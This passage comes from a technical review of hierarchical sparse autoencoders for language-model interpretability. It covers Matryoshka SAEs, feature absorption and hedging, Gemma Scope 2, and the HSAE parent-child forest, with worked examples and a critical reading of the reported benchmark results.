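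| | Parent fires on all tokens | Parent is silent on $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Error with the parent feature alone | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Error with both features | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary loss | $1.4\lambda$ | $1.0\lambda$ |
| Nested loss | $0.4 + 2.4\lambda$ | $0.8 + 1.6\lambda$ |

When the parent feature fires on $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, the inner dictionary fails to reconstruct only $\mathbf{c}$, which has a squared length of 1, so the squared error is 1. The error rises to 2 if the parent feature doesn't fire, because the inner dictionary then reconstructs neither vector. These tokens make up 40% of the data, so the average squared error rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

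The parent with a hole has a lower ordinary loss than the intact parent for any positive $\lambda$, but it has a lower nested loss only if $\lambda$ is greater than 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, the nested loss is 0.64 for the intact parent and 0.96 for the parent with a hole. So nesting doesn't remove the incentive for absorption, but it adds a penalty that can outweigh it.

Nesting protects against absorption only if a dictionary boundary falls between the parent and child features. If both are among the first 2,048 features, every nested dictionary contains both, and the incentive for absorption is as strong as before. Random prefixes can separate any two features, but seldom separate features that are close together in the dictionary's order.

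The nested loss also has no term linking a particular parent feature to a particular child. It produces an order in which early features reduce the error most when few features are available, so a feature for one very common word could come early without being broad in meaning. If the dictionary contains a punctuation feature and a comma feature, the user still has to work out that they belong together.

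### From a toy tree to children's stories

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with a known hierarchy. They arranged 20 properties in a tree, gave each its own direction in a 20-dimensional space, and let a child property occur only when its parent did. They then trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 features.

The ordinary SAE showed absorption. In the Matryoshka SAE, parent features kept firing when their children fired, and each decoder direction closely matched one true direction, though small overlaps remained. The test was favourable because both dictionaries had exactly as many features as the data had properties.

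The TinyStories model provides a more natural example. In an ordinary dictionary, its feature for female words often fails to fire on "Lily" and "Sue". A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features kept a feature that fires on female words in general, alongside features for "Lily", "Sue" and female names. A user of a hierarchical dictionary would want this, since the specific features exist and the broad one still fires where they do. But one example doesn't show how many other broad features survived.

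### Results on Gemma 2 2B

The larger test used activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on 500 million tokens at five levels of sparsity, with L0 from 20 to 320, and compared them with six other designs trained on the same data in the same order. At an L0 of 40, the comparison with BatchTopK looks like this:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
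| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of features per first letter | 3 | 1 |

Nested training can be expected to make reconstruction slightly worse, because it discourages splitting and absorption, which are efficient ways to use a limited number of active features. The decline of two percentage points seems small next to the drop in absorption. When the researchers fed the reconstructions back into Gemma, its next-token loss rose by about the same amount for both designs at higher L0.

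The Matryoshka features also overlapped less. Merged features that share a part, such as "red triangle" and "red square", have similar decoder directions, and the average similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour was considerably lower in the Matryoshka SAEs. The researchers also trained another SAE on the decoder directions themselves, to see how well a few shared parts could rebuild them. For the largest dictionaries they tested this way, the shared parts explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka ones, so the Matryoshka features still had a lot of structure in common.

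### Three tests of usefulness

Absorption rates for first letters say little about concepts that depend on meaning, so the researchers also used three tasks from the SAEBench suite.

Sparse probing measures whether a single feature captures a concept. The experimenter encodes labelled texts, averages each feature's activation over the tokens of each text, picks the feature that best separates the two classes, and trains a simple classifier on it. The suite has 35 such tasks, covering professions, sentiment, languages, program code and news topics. The score falls if a concept has split over several features, or if its feature fails to activate on some examples of it.

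Spurious correlation removal tests whether features separate two concepts that occur together in the data. The experimenter trains a classifier to recognise professions on biased examples, in which, say, every nurse is a woman, so the classifier may rely on gender. The experimenter then sets the features for gender to zero and measures how accurately the classifier identifies professions. A large improvement means those features carried the gender information but little about the profession.

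Targeted probe perturbation uses one classifier for each of several classes. The experimenter sets the features for one class to zero and checks how each classifier's performance changes. Ideally, the classifier for that class gets much worse and the others hardly change.

Matryoshka SAEs clearly scored best on the second and third tasks. On sparse probing, they beat BatchTopK at every L0 but were the best of the seven designs at only some L0 values. A language model described their features about as well as it described those of BatchTopK.

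The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs depends on dictionary size. Bussmann and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, averaging over three values of L0. As the dictionaries grew, the Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure, while the other designs often got worse. This is strong evidence that the method achieves its main purpose of letting a dictionary gain specific features without damaging the broad ones.

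Matryoshka SAEs showed no such advantage in tests on models trained only on chess or Othello. For these models, researchers know many of the properties that a good dictionary should contain, such as which piece stands on which square. Matryoshka SAEs found these properties about as well as other designs at low L0 and somewhat less well at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the chess model's small activation vectors, with 512 coordinates, may be part of the reason. The properties of a game board may also form less of a hierarchy than the concepts in ordinary text, which would leave less absorption to prevent.

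### Using the inner dictionaries on their own

A Matryoshka SAE might also replace a collection of separately trained dictionaries, since its first few thousand features form a small dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues tested this by comparing each of the five levels of a 36,864-feature nested SAE with a separate BatchTopK SAE of the same size and sparsity. The separate SAEs explained more variance at every size. The nested SAE's disadvantage in Gemma's next-token loss was largest for the smallest inner dictionary and shrank as more levels were included.

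In this test, the full dictionary had 32 active features on an average token, and 22 of them were among the first 2,304. Those early features make up a sixteenth of the dictionary but more than two thirds of the active ones. The specific features mostly add a few details to a reconstruction made largely of common ones.

The number of levels affects the balance between feature quality and reconstruction. With three levels instead of five, the SAE preserved Gemma's predictions better but had more absorption. With ten levels, absorption fell slightly, but the SAE preserved Gemma's predictions much less well and had much worse automated interpretability scores. These comparisons used shorter training runs of 200 million tokens.

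### Nesting sparsity instead of size

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, independently developed a different method that is also called a Matryoshka SAE. Their levels differ in how many features may fire, and every level can use the full dictionary. For a series of values $K_1 < K_2 < \dots < K_h$, each twice the one before, the SAE reconstructs the activation from its $K_i$ highest-scoring features. The loss is the weighted sum

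$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \alpha_i \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i$ is the reconstruction with $K_i$ features. The weights $\alpha_i$ are either all equal or larger for the sparser levels. The sets of active features are nested, because the four strongest features always include the two strongest. After training, the user can choose any $K$ or drop the limit and keep every feature with a positive score.

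The two methods share a name but affect absorption differently. We can see this in the earlier 60/40 example by comparing the average error at the more restricted level when the child feature has the direction $\mathbf{c}$ with the error when it has absorbed the parent.

| Restricted level | Child direction $\mathbf{c}$ | Child direction $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, parent silent |
|---|---|---|
| First feature only (nested sizes) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
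| Strongest feature only (nested sparsity) | 0.4 | 0 |

Absorption makes the restricted reconstruction worse with nested sizes. It makes the reconstruction perfect with nested sparsity, because the one permitted feature can be the child feature, which contains both vectors, so in this example at least, nested sparsity rewards absorption. Nested sparsity also gives features no fixed level, since the same feature may be the strongest on one input and the fiftieth on another.

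Zaigrajew and colleagues instead wanted an SAE that reconstructs CLIP's activations well without a fixed number of active features. CLIP is a model that represents images and text in one space. On ImageNet photographs, their version with extra weight on the sparse levels left 0.7% of the variance unexplained, with about 83% of its features at zero. A TopK SAE with $K = 256$ left 1.1% unexplained with 90% at zero, so the better reconstruction came with more active features. Their SAE's code is dense by the standards of language-model SAEs. In the Gemma experiment, an L0 of 40 meant that fewer than 0.1% of the features were active.

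As evidence of a learned hierarchy, they rebuilt activations from a growing number of features, strongest first. Reconstructions from TopK SAEs trained with 32 or 64 active features stopped improving soon after that number, while those from the nested SAEs kept improving. A nested SAE can therefore use fewer or more features, with reconstruction quality changing gradually. This doesn't show that the strongest features are broader in meaning than the weaker ones, and none of the paper's main measures tests for absorption.

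### Hedging in the small inner dictionaries

*Feature Hedging* argues that Matryoshka SAEs replace one distortion with another, because an inner dictionary with 2,048 features is a small SAE, and small SAEs mix correlated concepts into one feature.

In the 60/40 example, if only the inner level counted, the best direction for its single feature would be $0.89\mathbf{p}+0.45\mathbf{c}$ instead of $\mathbf{p}$, and the error would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

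Absorption and hedging change the parent's encoder direction in opposite ways. Absorption subtracts part of the child's direction, and hedging adds part of it. *Feature Hedging* proposes to balance the two by giving each level its own weight:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{t=1}^{r} \beta_t \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_t$ features. (SAEs with a sparsity penalty apply it at each level too, with the same weight.) If every $\beta_t$ is 1, this is the usual nested loss. If only the outermost weight is nonzero, it is the loss of an ordinary SAE.

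The researchers tried this on artificial data with one parent feature, present in 25% of inputs, and three child features, each present in 15% of the inputs with the parent. The inner dictionary contained a single feature. With an inner weight of zero, the learned parent feature had holes. When the inner level trained without any influence from the outer one, which is equivalent to an infinite inner weight, the learned parent feature included parts of all three children. At a weight of 0.25, the two distortions nearly cancelled, and the SAE learned almost exactly the true directions.

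For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers trained dictionaries of 32,768 features with five levels, the smallest containing 128 features. They set each level's weight in the loss to a fixed multiple of the next larger level's weight. With a multiplier of 0.75, the weights from the innermost level to the outermost are 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. Across ten training runs for each multiplier, values around 0.75 did better than both the usual nested loss and an ordinary SAE on sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation and feature splitting, while absorption stayed low. Spurious correlation removal was the exception, as it improved when the inner levels gained weight. The researchers had expected it to agree with targeted probe perturbation and can't fully explain why it didn't.

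Bussmann and colleagues had tried a similar change and rejected it. They weighted each level by the number of features it adds, which helped preserve Gemma's predictions but increased absorption and worsened spurious correlation removal. The two findings are less contradictory than they seem, because this weighting reduces the inner levels' influence much more. With the five sizes of the main experiment, it would give the innermost level about one seventeenth of the outermost level's weight, compared with about a third for a multiplier of 0.75. Reducing the inner levels' weight may help until it makes the SAE too similar to an ordinary one.

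Bussmann and colleagues also tested the opposite extreme, in which the outer levels do not influence the inner features. Absorption improved at low L0, but sparse probing and spurious correlation removal got worse, as one would expect if the inner features hedged more.

No single set of weights can be right for every feature, because the best weight for a parent depends on how often its children occur with it, which varies between concepts. *Feature Hedging* shows cases in which one weight can't balance all the distortions, and suggests learning a separate weight for each feature. For now, the choice of level sizes and weights matters, and users without labelled concepts can't check it directly.

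### Errors that later levels inherit

A mistake in an early feature affects every level that contains it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) base a theorem on this in *SAE++*. The theorem favours their own design, which trains a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first.

They imagine that each level has an ideal set of meaningful directions, and that the dictionary contains some "nuisance" directions instead, which help reconstruction but have no meaning. The theorem measures the mismatch between the space that the actual directions span and the space that the ideal ones span. Each nuisance direction adds at least 2 to the mismatch at every level that includes it, 1 for the direction that should not be there and 1 for the direction it displaces. If $q$ nuisance directions are at positions $p_1, \dots, p_q$, and $C(p)$ is the number of levels that include position $p$, then

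$$\text{total mismatch} \;\ge\; 2 \sum_{i=1}^{q} C(p_i) .$$

With the five sizes used for Gemma, a nuisance direction among the first 2,048 features adds at least 10, and one in the last group adds at least 2.

The inequality follows from counting the same mistake once per level, which limits its practical meaning, because someone who uses only the full dictionary encounters the bad feature once. When Zhao and colleagues correct for the repeated counting, their theorem shows only that a Matryoshka SAE's error is at least as large as their own design's, so the two could be equal. The proof also replaces the SAE with a linear projection that uses every direction on every input. A real SAE uses a few dozen directions per input, and a bad feature does no harm on inputs where it is inactive. Zhao and colleagues say they want to isolate a structural weakness, not to prove that the method always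 fails.

Their experiments covered three models that process images and text, each with four image datasets. The main score measures how similar in meaning the specific features under one broad feature are. Matryoshka SAEs came second to SAE++ in 11 of the 12 combinations, often far ahead of the designs without levels. These scores suggest that a better grouping is possible, but they don't measure whether errors carry over from an early level to a later one, so they don't test the theorem's explanation.

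### Features that change from one training run to the next

If two training runs on the same data produce different features, a hierarchy found in one may be partly an accident of the random starting point. *Position* cites overlaps as low as 30% between ordinary SAEs that differ only in their random starting points. It measures consistency by pairing the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize their average absolute cosine similarity. Its TopK SAEs for a language model reached about 0.80, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries.

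Nested training does not specifically address this, because the loss has no term that compares runs. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to extract a core of features that stay useful when everything around them changes. They use the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of about 65,000 features.

They start from a published Matryoshka SAE and score each feature in its smallest level. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the gradient of Gemma's next-token loss with respect to the activation, and let $\mathbf{d}_j$ have length 1. The score of feature $j$ on one token is

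$$\lvert f_j \,(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{d}_j) \rvert ,$$

which estimates how much the loss would change if the feature's contribution disappeared. If a feature fires with strength 3, and a step of length 1 along its direction changes the loss by 0.1, it scores 0.3. For each feature they take the 99th percentile over many tokens, so that features with a large effect on a small share of tokens can still rank high. They keep the smallest set of features that accounts for 90% of the total score.

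This set becomes the core of a new SAE. Only the core's encoder directions carry over, and they stay frozen. All the biases, the whole decoder and the other features start from random values. Every nested reconstruction includes the core, which is also exempt from the sparsity limit. After training, the researchers score the core and the smallest group of new features together, select a new core and repeat the process. They ran seven cycles and kept the 197 features they had selected after both of the last two.

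A control experiment shows that the 197 selected directions are useful. The SAE kept using the core throughout training with these directions, but the core's activity fell towards zero when the researchers replaced them with random ones.

It is less clear that the method makes SAEs consistent in the sense that matters for a hierarchy. The researchers copy the frozen directions from one cycle to the next, so a feature that persists has remained useful but has not been rediscovered by an independent run. A core feature may also behave differently in each new SAE because, as Martin-Linares and Ling acknowledge, they fix only the direction it detects, while its bias and decoder direction start over. The procedure also depended on sparsity. Cores carried over well when $K$ was 160 or 320, hardly at all when it was between 20 and 80, and training collapsed at 640.

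New SAEs with the 197-feature core had lower absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs and did better on RAVEL, which tests whether one can change a single fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. However, the new SAEs' automated interpretability scores fell sharply at the lowest L0 values. The core's exemption from the sparsity limit makes the comparison slightly uneven, but the trends were similar in a version without the exemption. Finding the core takes several full training runs, although each SAE that reuses it takes no more training than usual.

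### Nested training in public releases

Nested training is now used in SAEs that other researchers can download. The largest such release is Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind (2025) released on 19 December 2025. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2* that it covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features, and four layers of each model also have dictionaries with up to a million. The SAEs combine Matryoshka training with JumpReLU, so Matryoshka training doesn't depend on BatchTopK.

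McDougall and colleagues also penalise features that fire very often, and report that a strong version removes every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. This could work against the purpose of nested training, because a feature that fired on every punctuation mark might exceed that limit, and the penalty would then favour splitting it up.

The order of the features also helps in initialising SAEs that cover several layers at once, which take a lot of compute to train from scratch. Gemma Scope 2 started its multi-layer SAEs from the first features of each single-layer SAE, since those contribute most to reconstruction. At first this produced many duplicates, because neighbouring layers have early features for the same concepts. So the researchers went through the layers in order and, for each feature they chose, excluded the most similar features in later layers.

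Smaller projects also use nested training. The vision model *CFM* (2026) represents image patches with a Matryoshka SAE whose 8,192 features are split into six groups. The first group has less than 1% of the features, and the last has more than half.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, Matryoshka training helps SAEs "detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws". However, the technical paper lists as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help to resolve feature splitting. It evaluates the dictionaries on reconstruction, firing frequency and automated interpretability.

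## A series of growing dictionaries linked into trees

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which broad feature a specific one belongs under. Researchers can add such links after training, but training won't have encouraged the linked features to fit together. In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) introduce the hierarchical sparse autoencoder (HSAE), which learns the features and the links at the same time. An HSAE is a series of SAEs of growing size in which most features have one parent in the next smaller dictionary.

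The main model has four dictionaries, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features, trained on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionaries share no features, so there are 30,720 in total. Each dictionary has its own encoder and decoder and must reconstruct the activation on its own.

This separation removes one reason that SAEs lose broad features. In an ordinary SAE, a punctuation feature and a comma feature compete to be among the limited number of features active at once. In HSAE, they can belong to different dictionaries, each with its own sparsity penalty, so both can fire on a comma without competing. Absorption can still happen between two features in the same dictionary.

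### The parent-child loss

In outline, HSAE adds one term to the usual losses of its four SAEs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{4} \Big( \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_\ell \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_\ell\, S(\mathbf{f}_\ell) \Big) + \rho\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{pc}} .$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_\ell$ is the reconstruction from dictionary $\ell$, and $\lambda_\ell$ is the weight of its sparsity penalty. The training program repeatedly adjusts $\lambda_\ell$ to bring L0 near a target. The new term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pc}}$, with weight $\rho = 0.01$, pushes each parent's activity to match the combined activity of its children.

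The simplest penalty with this aim compares what a parent adds to its reconstruction with what its children together add to theirs:

$$\Big\lVert f_p\,\mathbf{d}_p - \sum_{c \in C(p)} f_c\,\mathbf{d}_c \Big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $C(p)$ is the set of children of parent $p$. The earlier punctuation example shows how such a penalty works. The small dictionary's shared feature reconstructs both marks as $\mathbf{m} = \mathbf{p}+\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{c}_1+\mathbf{c}_2)$. Its two children in the larger dictionary reconstruct commas as $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_1$ and full stops as $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_2$. On a comma, the possible cases are:

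| What fires on a comma | Parent adds | Children add | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and comma child | $\mathbf{m}$ | $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_1$ | 0.5 |
| Parent and both children | $\mathbf{m}$ | $2\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_1+\mathbf{c}_2$ | 1.5 |
| Parent only | $\mathbf{m}$ | nothing | 1.5 |
| Comma child only | nothing | $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_1$ | 2 |

The penalty is lowest when the parent fires with exactly one child. It doesn't reach zero, because a single parent direction can't equal two different children. The best compromise is the mean of the two children's contributions, $\mathbf{m}$, which is also the direction that reconstructs the two marks best. So in this example the parent-child loss doesn't make reconstruction worse.

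The penalty also encourages a child feature to include what its parent represents. If the comma child had the direction $\mathbf{c}_1$ instead of $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_1$, it would leave out the punctuation component $\mathbf{p}$, and the penalty on a comma would rise from 0.5 to 1.5. A child in HSAE is therefore a more specific replacement for its parent, whereas later features in a Matryoshka SAE add detail to what the earlier ones have reconstructed.

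### Swapping a parent for its children

HSAE also links the levels through random swaps. When a smaller dictionary reconstructs an activation, the training program occasionally replaces a parent's contribution with the sum of its children's contributions. If the sum is a good substitute, the reconstruction error hardly rises. In the punctuation example it even falls, because the comma child reduces the error on a comma from 0.5 to 0. But if no child fires on that comma, nothing replaces the parent's contribution and the error rises to 2. Swapping therefore discourages gaps in the children's coverage of their parent's feature.

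The printed formula for the swap doesn't agree with the description around it. It amounts to replacing the parent's contribution with

$$z\, f_p\,\mathbf{d}_p + (1-z) \sum_{c \in C(p)} f_c\,\mathbf{d}_c , \qquad z \sim \text{Bernoulli}(r) ,$$

which means that $z$ is 1 with probability $r$ and 0 otherwise. With $r$ at 5%, the parent would keep its place only 5% of the time, and its children would replace it the other 95%. The average error on a comma would be $0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.025$, almost all of it measured with the parent absent. If swaps happen 5% of the time, the average is $0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.475$, and the parent does most of its own reconstruction.

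Luo and colleagues almost certainly intended the second reading. They call $r$ the perturbation rate and report that training becomes noisy when it is too high. They also say that setting both $\rho$ and $r$ to zero would turn HSAE into a set of independent SAEs. But under the printed formula, $r=0$ would replace every parent every time, so the SAEs would not be independent. A reimplementation should therefore set $z$ to 1 with probability $1-r$.

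### How features get their parents

Both mechanisms depend on which features are parent and child, and those links have to change as the features develop. Every 5,000 training steps, the program compares encoder directions in neighbouring dictionaries and gives each feature the most similar feature in the next smaller dictionary as its parent. The 20% of features with the weakest matches get no parent. Each of these starts its own tree, so the whole structure is a forest.

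Each dictionary is twice the size of the one before and 80% of its features have parents, so features in all but the largest dictionary have an average of 1.6 children. With batches of 1,024, one pass through the 100 million training activations takes about 98,000 steps, enough for 19 rounds of reassignment. Training the four levels takes about six hours on Nvidia A800 processors, somewhat longer than training four separate SAEs.

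Decoder directions and co-activation gave almost the same agreement between parents and children as the chosen encoder directions, which were the easiest to use during training.

### Trees for time, money and writing

Luo and colleagues illustrate the result with trees for science, time, finance and writing. The root of the time tree responds to references to time in general. It has one child for the scale of days and another for longer periods such as weeks and months. The branch for days divides into "today" and "tonight", the word "day", and parts of the day such as "morning" and "pm". The branch for longer periods contains a feature for adverbs and one for units such as "week".

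The finance tree first splits into two branches, one for funding and financial capacity and the other for transactions and obligations. Under funding, one feature covers scholarships and awards, and another covers looser expressions of wealth, such as "deep pockets". The transaction branch separates proceeds and cash payments from taxes and fees. The writing tree has four main branches: writing, reading, text content and written material. The written material branch divides into documents and paper.

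A person could easily have drawn these trees, although they do not follow a single principle. The time tree first divides by duration, but one of its later features is a grammatical class. Paper is grouped under written material, but strictly it is something people write on. Luo and colleagues warn that their labels simplify what the features respond to and that some contexts contradict the labels. They also chose the examples, so the trees show that HSAE can find sensible families but not how often it does.

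The design also limits what a tree can represent. Every HSAE has a fixed number of levels, regardless of how many levels of detail a subject naturally has. As in a Matryoshka SAE, a very common but specific concept may end up at the broadest level. Each feature can have only one parent, so a feature for commas in French text that might belong under both "punctuation" and "French" would be placed under only one. This problem may be common, since Bricken and colleagues found features with several parents when they compared dictionaries of different sizes.

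### Comparison with links added after training

To measure the effect of joint training, Luo and colleagues also trained four separate SAEs of the same sizes and linked them afterwards with the same similarity rule. They compared the two sets of trees in three ways.

The first measure, the Hamming distance, shows how well the children predict their parents. The prediction is that a parent is active whenever at least one of its children is, and the distance is the number of parents for which this is wrong. If parents 1, 2 and 3 are active but the active children belong to parents 2, 3 and 5, the distance is 2, because the prediction misses parent 1 and wrongly includes parent 5.

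The other two measures are conditional probabilities, averaged over all linked pairs. P(parent | child) is the share of tokens activating a child that also activate its parent, and P(child | parent) is the share of tokens activating a parent that also activate a given child. The table gives the results at an L0 of about 50, with HSAE first and the separately trained SAEs second.

| Model and layer | Hamming distance (lower is better) | P(parent \| child) | P(child \| parent) |
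|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 23.2 / 34.6 | 0.752 / 0.651 | 0.403 / 0.331 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 21.3 / 36.1 | 0.769 / 0.662 | 0.432 / 0.343 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 19.4 / 30.6 | 0.800 / 0.729 | 0.461 / 0.395 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 18 | 28.7 / 46.4 | 0.347 / 0.309 | 0.197 / 0.179 |

HSAE did better in every comparison. At layer 13, its Hamming distance was about 41% lower than that of the separate SAEs, and the gap was the same when L0 was 80 or 100. Reconstruction hardly changed. Averaged over the four dictionaries, HSAE explained 71.3% of the variance at layer 13, compared with 71.4% for the separate SAEs.

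The absolute numbers are less impressive than the improvements. If the Hamming distances are counts per token, as their size suggests, always predicting no active parents would score about 50. HSAE's 21.3 is much better, but it still means many wrong predictions on a typical token. At layer 13 of Gemma, a child fires without its parent 23% of the time on average. In Qwen3 4B this happens about 65% of the time, so most child firings there break the rule that a specific concept implies the broader one. The improvement over separate training carries over to Qwen but the mostly consistent hierarchy does not, so these results only partly support Luo and colleagues' conclusion that the method doesn't depend on the model.

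Chance can't explain the Gemma figures. With 50 active features, an average feature in the smallest dictionary fires on 2.4% of tokens, and the average is lower in larger dictionaries, so an unrelated parent would seldom be active when its child is. Very frequent features could still match by chance. *Tree SAE* describes a feature with no clear meaning that fires on a fifth of all tokens, often enough to look like the parent of almost any other feature.

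The two probabilities are also closely related. Both start from the number of tokens on which parent and child fire together; P(parent | child) divides it by the child's firings, and P(child | parent) by the parent's. Because L0 is the same in every dictionary and each dictionary is twice as large as the one before, a child fires about half as often as its parent on average. P(child | parent) should then be roughly half of P(parent | child), which is close to what the table shows, so reporting both adds little evidence.

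Luo and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version, Gemma 2 2B layer 13 | Hamming distance |
|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, linked afterwards | 36.1 |
| HSAE without the parent-child loss | 29.7 |
| HSAE with links frozen early in training | 24.2 |
| HSAE with a parent for every feature | 24.0 |
| HSAE with at most two children per parent | 22.8 |
| HSAE without swapping | 22.2 |
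| Full HSAE | 21.3 |

Swapping lowers the distance by 6.4 when used without the parent-child loss, but by only 0.9 when added to a model that already has the loss. These figures suggest that the two mechanisms mostly have the same effect, although Luo and colleagues call them complementary. Someone who wanted a simpler method could leave out swapping and lose little. Large values of $\rho$ or $r$ improve the agreement between levels but reduce the variance explained.

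The version that gave every feature a parent did worse than the full model, which supports leaving the weakest matches unlinked. But part of that difference may come from the forced links alone, since linking the features with the poorest matches would probably add wrong predictions even if the features stayed the same.

### Does the linking damage the features?

Luo and colleagues tested each dictionary as a separate SAE on the SAEBench suite to check whether the forest's features are worse than ordinary ones. The table again lists HSAE first and the separately trained SAE second. Higher is better in every column, including absorption, which is shown as one minus the absorption score.

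| Dictionary size | Absorption | Automated interpretability | RAVEL | Spurious correlation removal | Sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.983 / 0.988 | 0.807 / 0.813 | 0.521 / 0.539 | 0.272 / 0.245 | 0.868 / 0.863 |
| 4,096 | 0.981 / 0.974 | 0.814 / 0.829 | 0.582 / 0.609 | 0.286 / 0.302 | 0.873 / 0.879 |
| 8,192 | 0.951 / 0.901 | 0.859 / 0.854 | 0.627 / 0.627 | 0.314 / 0.320 | 0.874 / 0.862 |
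| 16,384 | 0.922 / 0.844 | 0.869 / 0.861 | 0.654 / 0.661 | 0.324 / 0.338 | 0.873 / 0.855 |

The separate SAEs outperform HSAE on RAVEL at three of the four sizes and tie with it at the other. They also do better on spurious correlation removal at the three largest sizes and on automated interpretability at the two smallest. HSAE does better on sparse probing at every size but one.

Many of these gaps are too small to be reliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed, and calculated how large a difference between two single scores must be to be reliable. For automated interpretability, the threshold was 0.016, which is larger than any gap on that test in the table. For RAVEL it was 0.004, so HSAE's three losses there, of 0.007 to 0.027, exceed the test's noise. For sparse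 probing it was 0.012, which HSAE's lead clearly exceeds only at the largest size. These thresholds are probably too low, because they don't include differences between training runs.

Chanin also advises against using spurious correlation removal to evaluate SAEs, partly because the score can fall as an SAE trains. Equal scores on sparse probing are weak evidence of equal quality, because in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with parts frozen at random values scored only 3 to 8% below fully trained ones on the same kind of test.

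HSAE differs most clearly from the separate SAEs in absorption. In the two larger dictionaries, its absorption score is about half theirs (0.049 against 0.099, and 0.078 against 0.156). Luo and colleagues did not design HSAE to reduce absorption, but they suggest that a hierarchy may help in general, since Matryoshka SAEs show the same benefit.

The links between dictionaries may explain this. Among the separate SAEs, absorption is only 0.012 in the smallest dictionary and grows with size, so small dictionaries have nearly intact letter features. If a letter feature in a large dictionary has an intact feature for the same letter as its parent, the parent-child loss discourages it from missing words it should fire on. This protection would be incomplete, because if the feature for "short" is another child of the same parent, the children's combined activity still matches the parent when the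 letter feature doesn't fire on that word.

### Does the loss create the hierarchy that the metrics reward?

The parent-child loss trains parents and children to be active together, and the Hamming distance and the two probabilities measure whether they are. The separate SAEs weren't trained this way, so HSAE's better scores show that the loss works as intended, but they can't show that Gemma itself organises concepts in a hierarchy.

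The version with frozen links illustrates this concern more concretely. Its tree was fixed early in training and could not change as the features kept developing. Even so, its Hamming distance fell to 24.2, about 80% of the improvement from 36.1 to 21.3. Luo and colleagues compare this version with the full model and conclude that links and features need to develop together. But comparing it with the separate SAEs suggests that features largely adapt to whatever parent they are given. The early links weren't arbitrary, however, since they already joined similar features.

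Links that aren't hierarchical may also produce good scores. If a parent's only child is a copy of it, such as a second version of a punctuation feature rather than a feature for commas, the two always fire together and all three measures are perfect. The parent-child penalty is also zero, so training favours copies in this case. They could be common, because most features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries that Peng and colleagues trained for embedding models had a match in every larger dictionary. Separating the scores for parents with one child from those for parents with several would show how much of the result depends on such links.

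Some of the evidence from Luo and colleagues is not a direct result of the loss. When a language model judged pairs of features from example texts, it accepted more of HSAE's links as parent and child than of the links added after training. The absorption test ignores the links, so the difference in absorption is also independent of the tree. But their two-dimensional maps of activations, in which children of the same parent lie close together, add little. The program gives features the same parent because their encoder directions are similar to that parent's, so the inputs that activate them should tend to be similar too.

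The nearly unchanged reconstruction is more informative. If the links had forced features into an unnatural arrangement, the variance explained would probably have fallen, as it did when Luo and colleagues made $\rho$ very large. At the setting they chose, the activations are at least compatible with the forest, but they may also be compatible with many other forests, because quite different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well.

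Building a hierarchy into training can also make linked features fire consistently even when the links have no meaning. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found this in image models for H-SAE, a different design by Muchane and colleagues in which the links are fixed from the start. They didn't test HSAE, whose links follow similarity and can change. A direct test would be to train HSAE with randomly chosen parents. If the random trees reached a similar Hamming distance without losing reconstruction quality, that distance would be little evidence of how the model organises its concepts.

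## Dictionaries in which a child feature fires only with its parent

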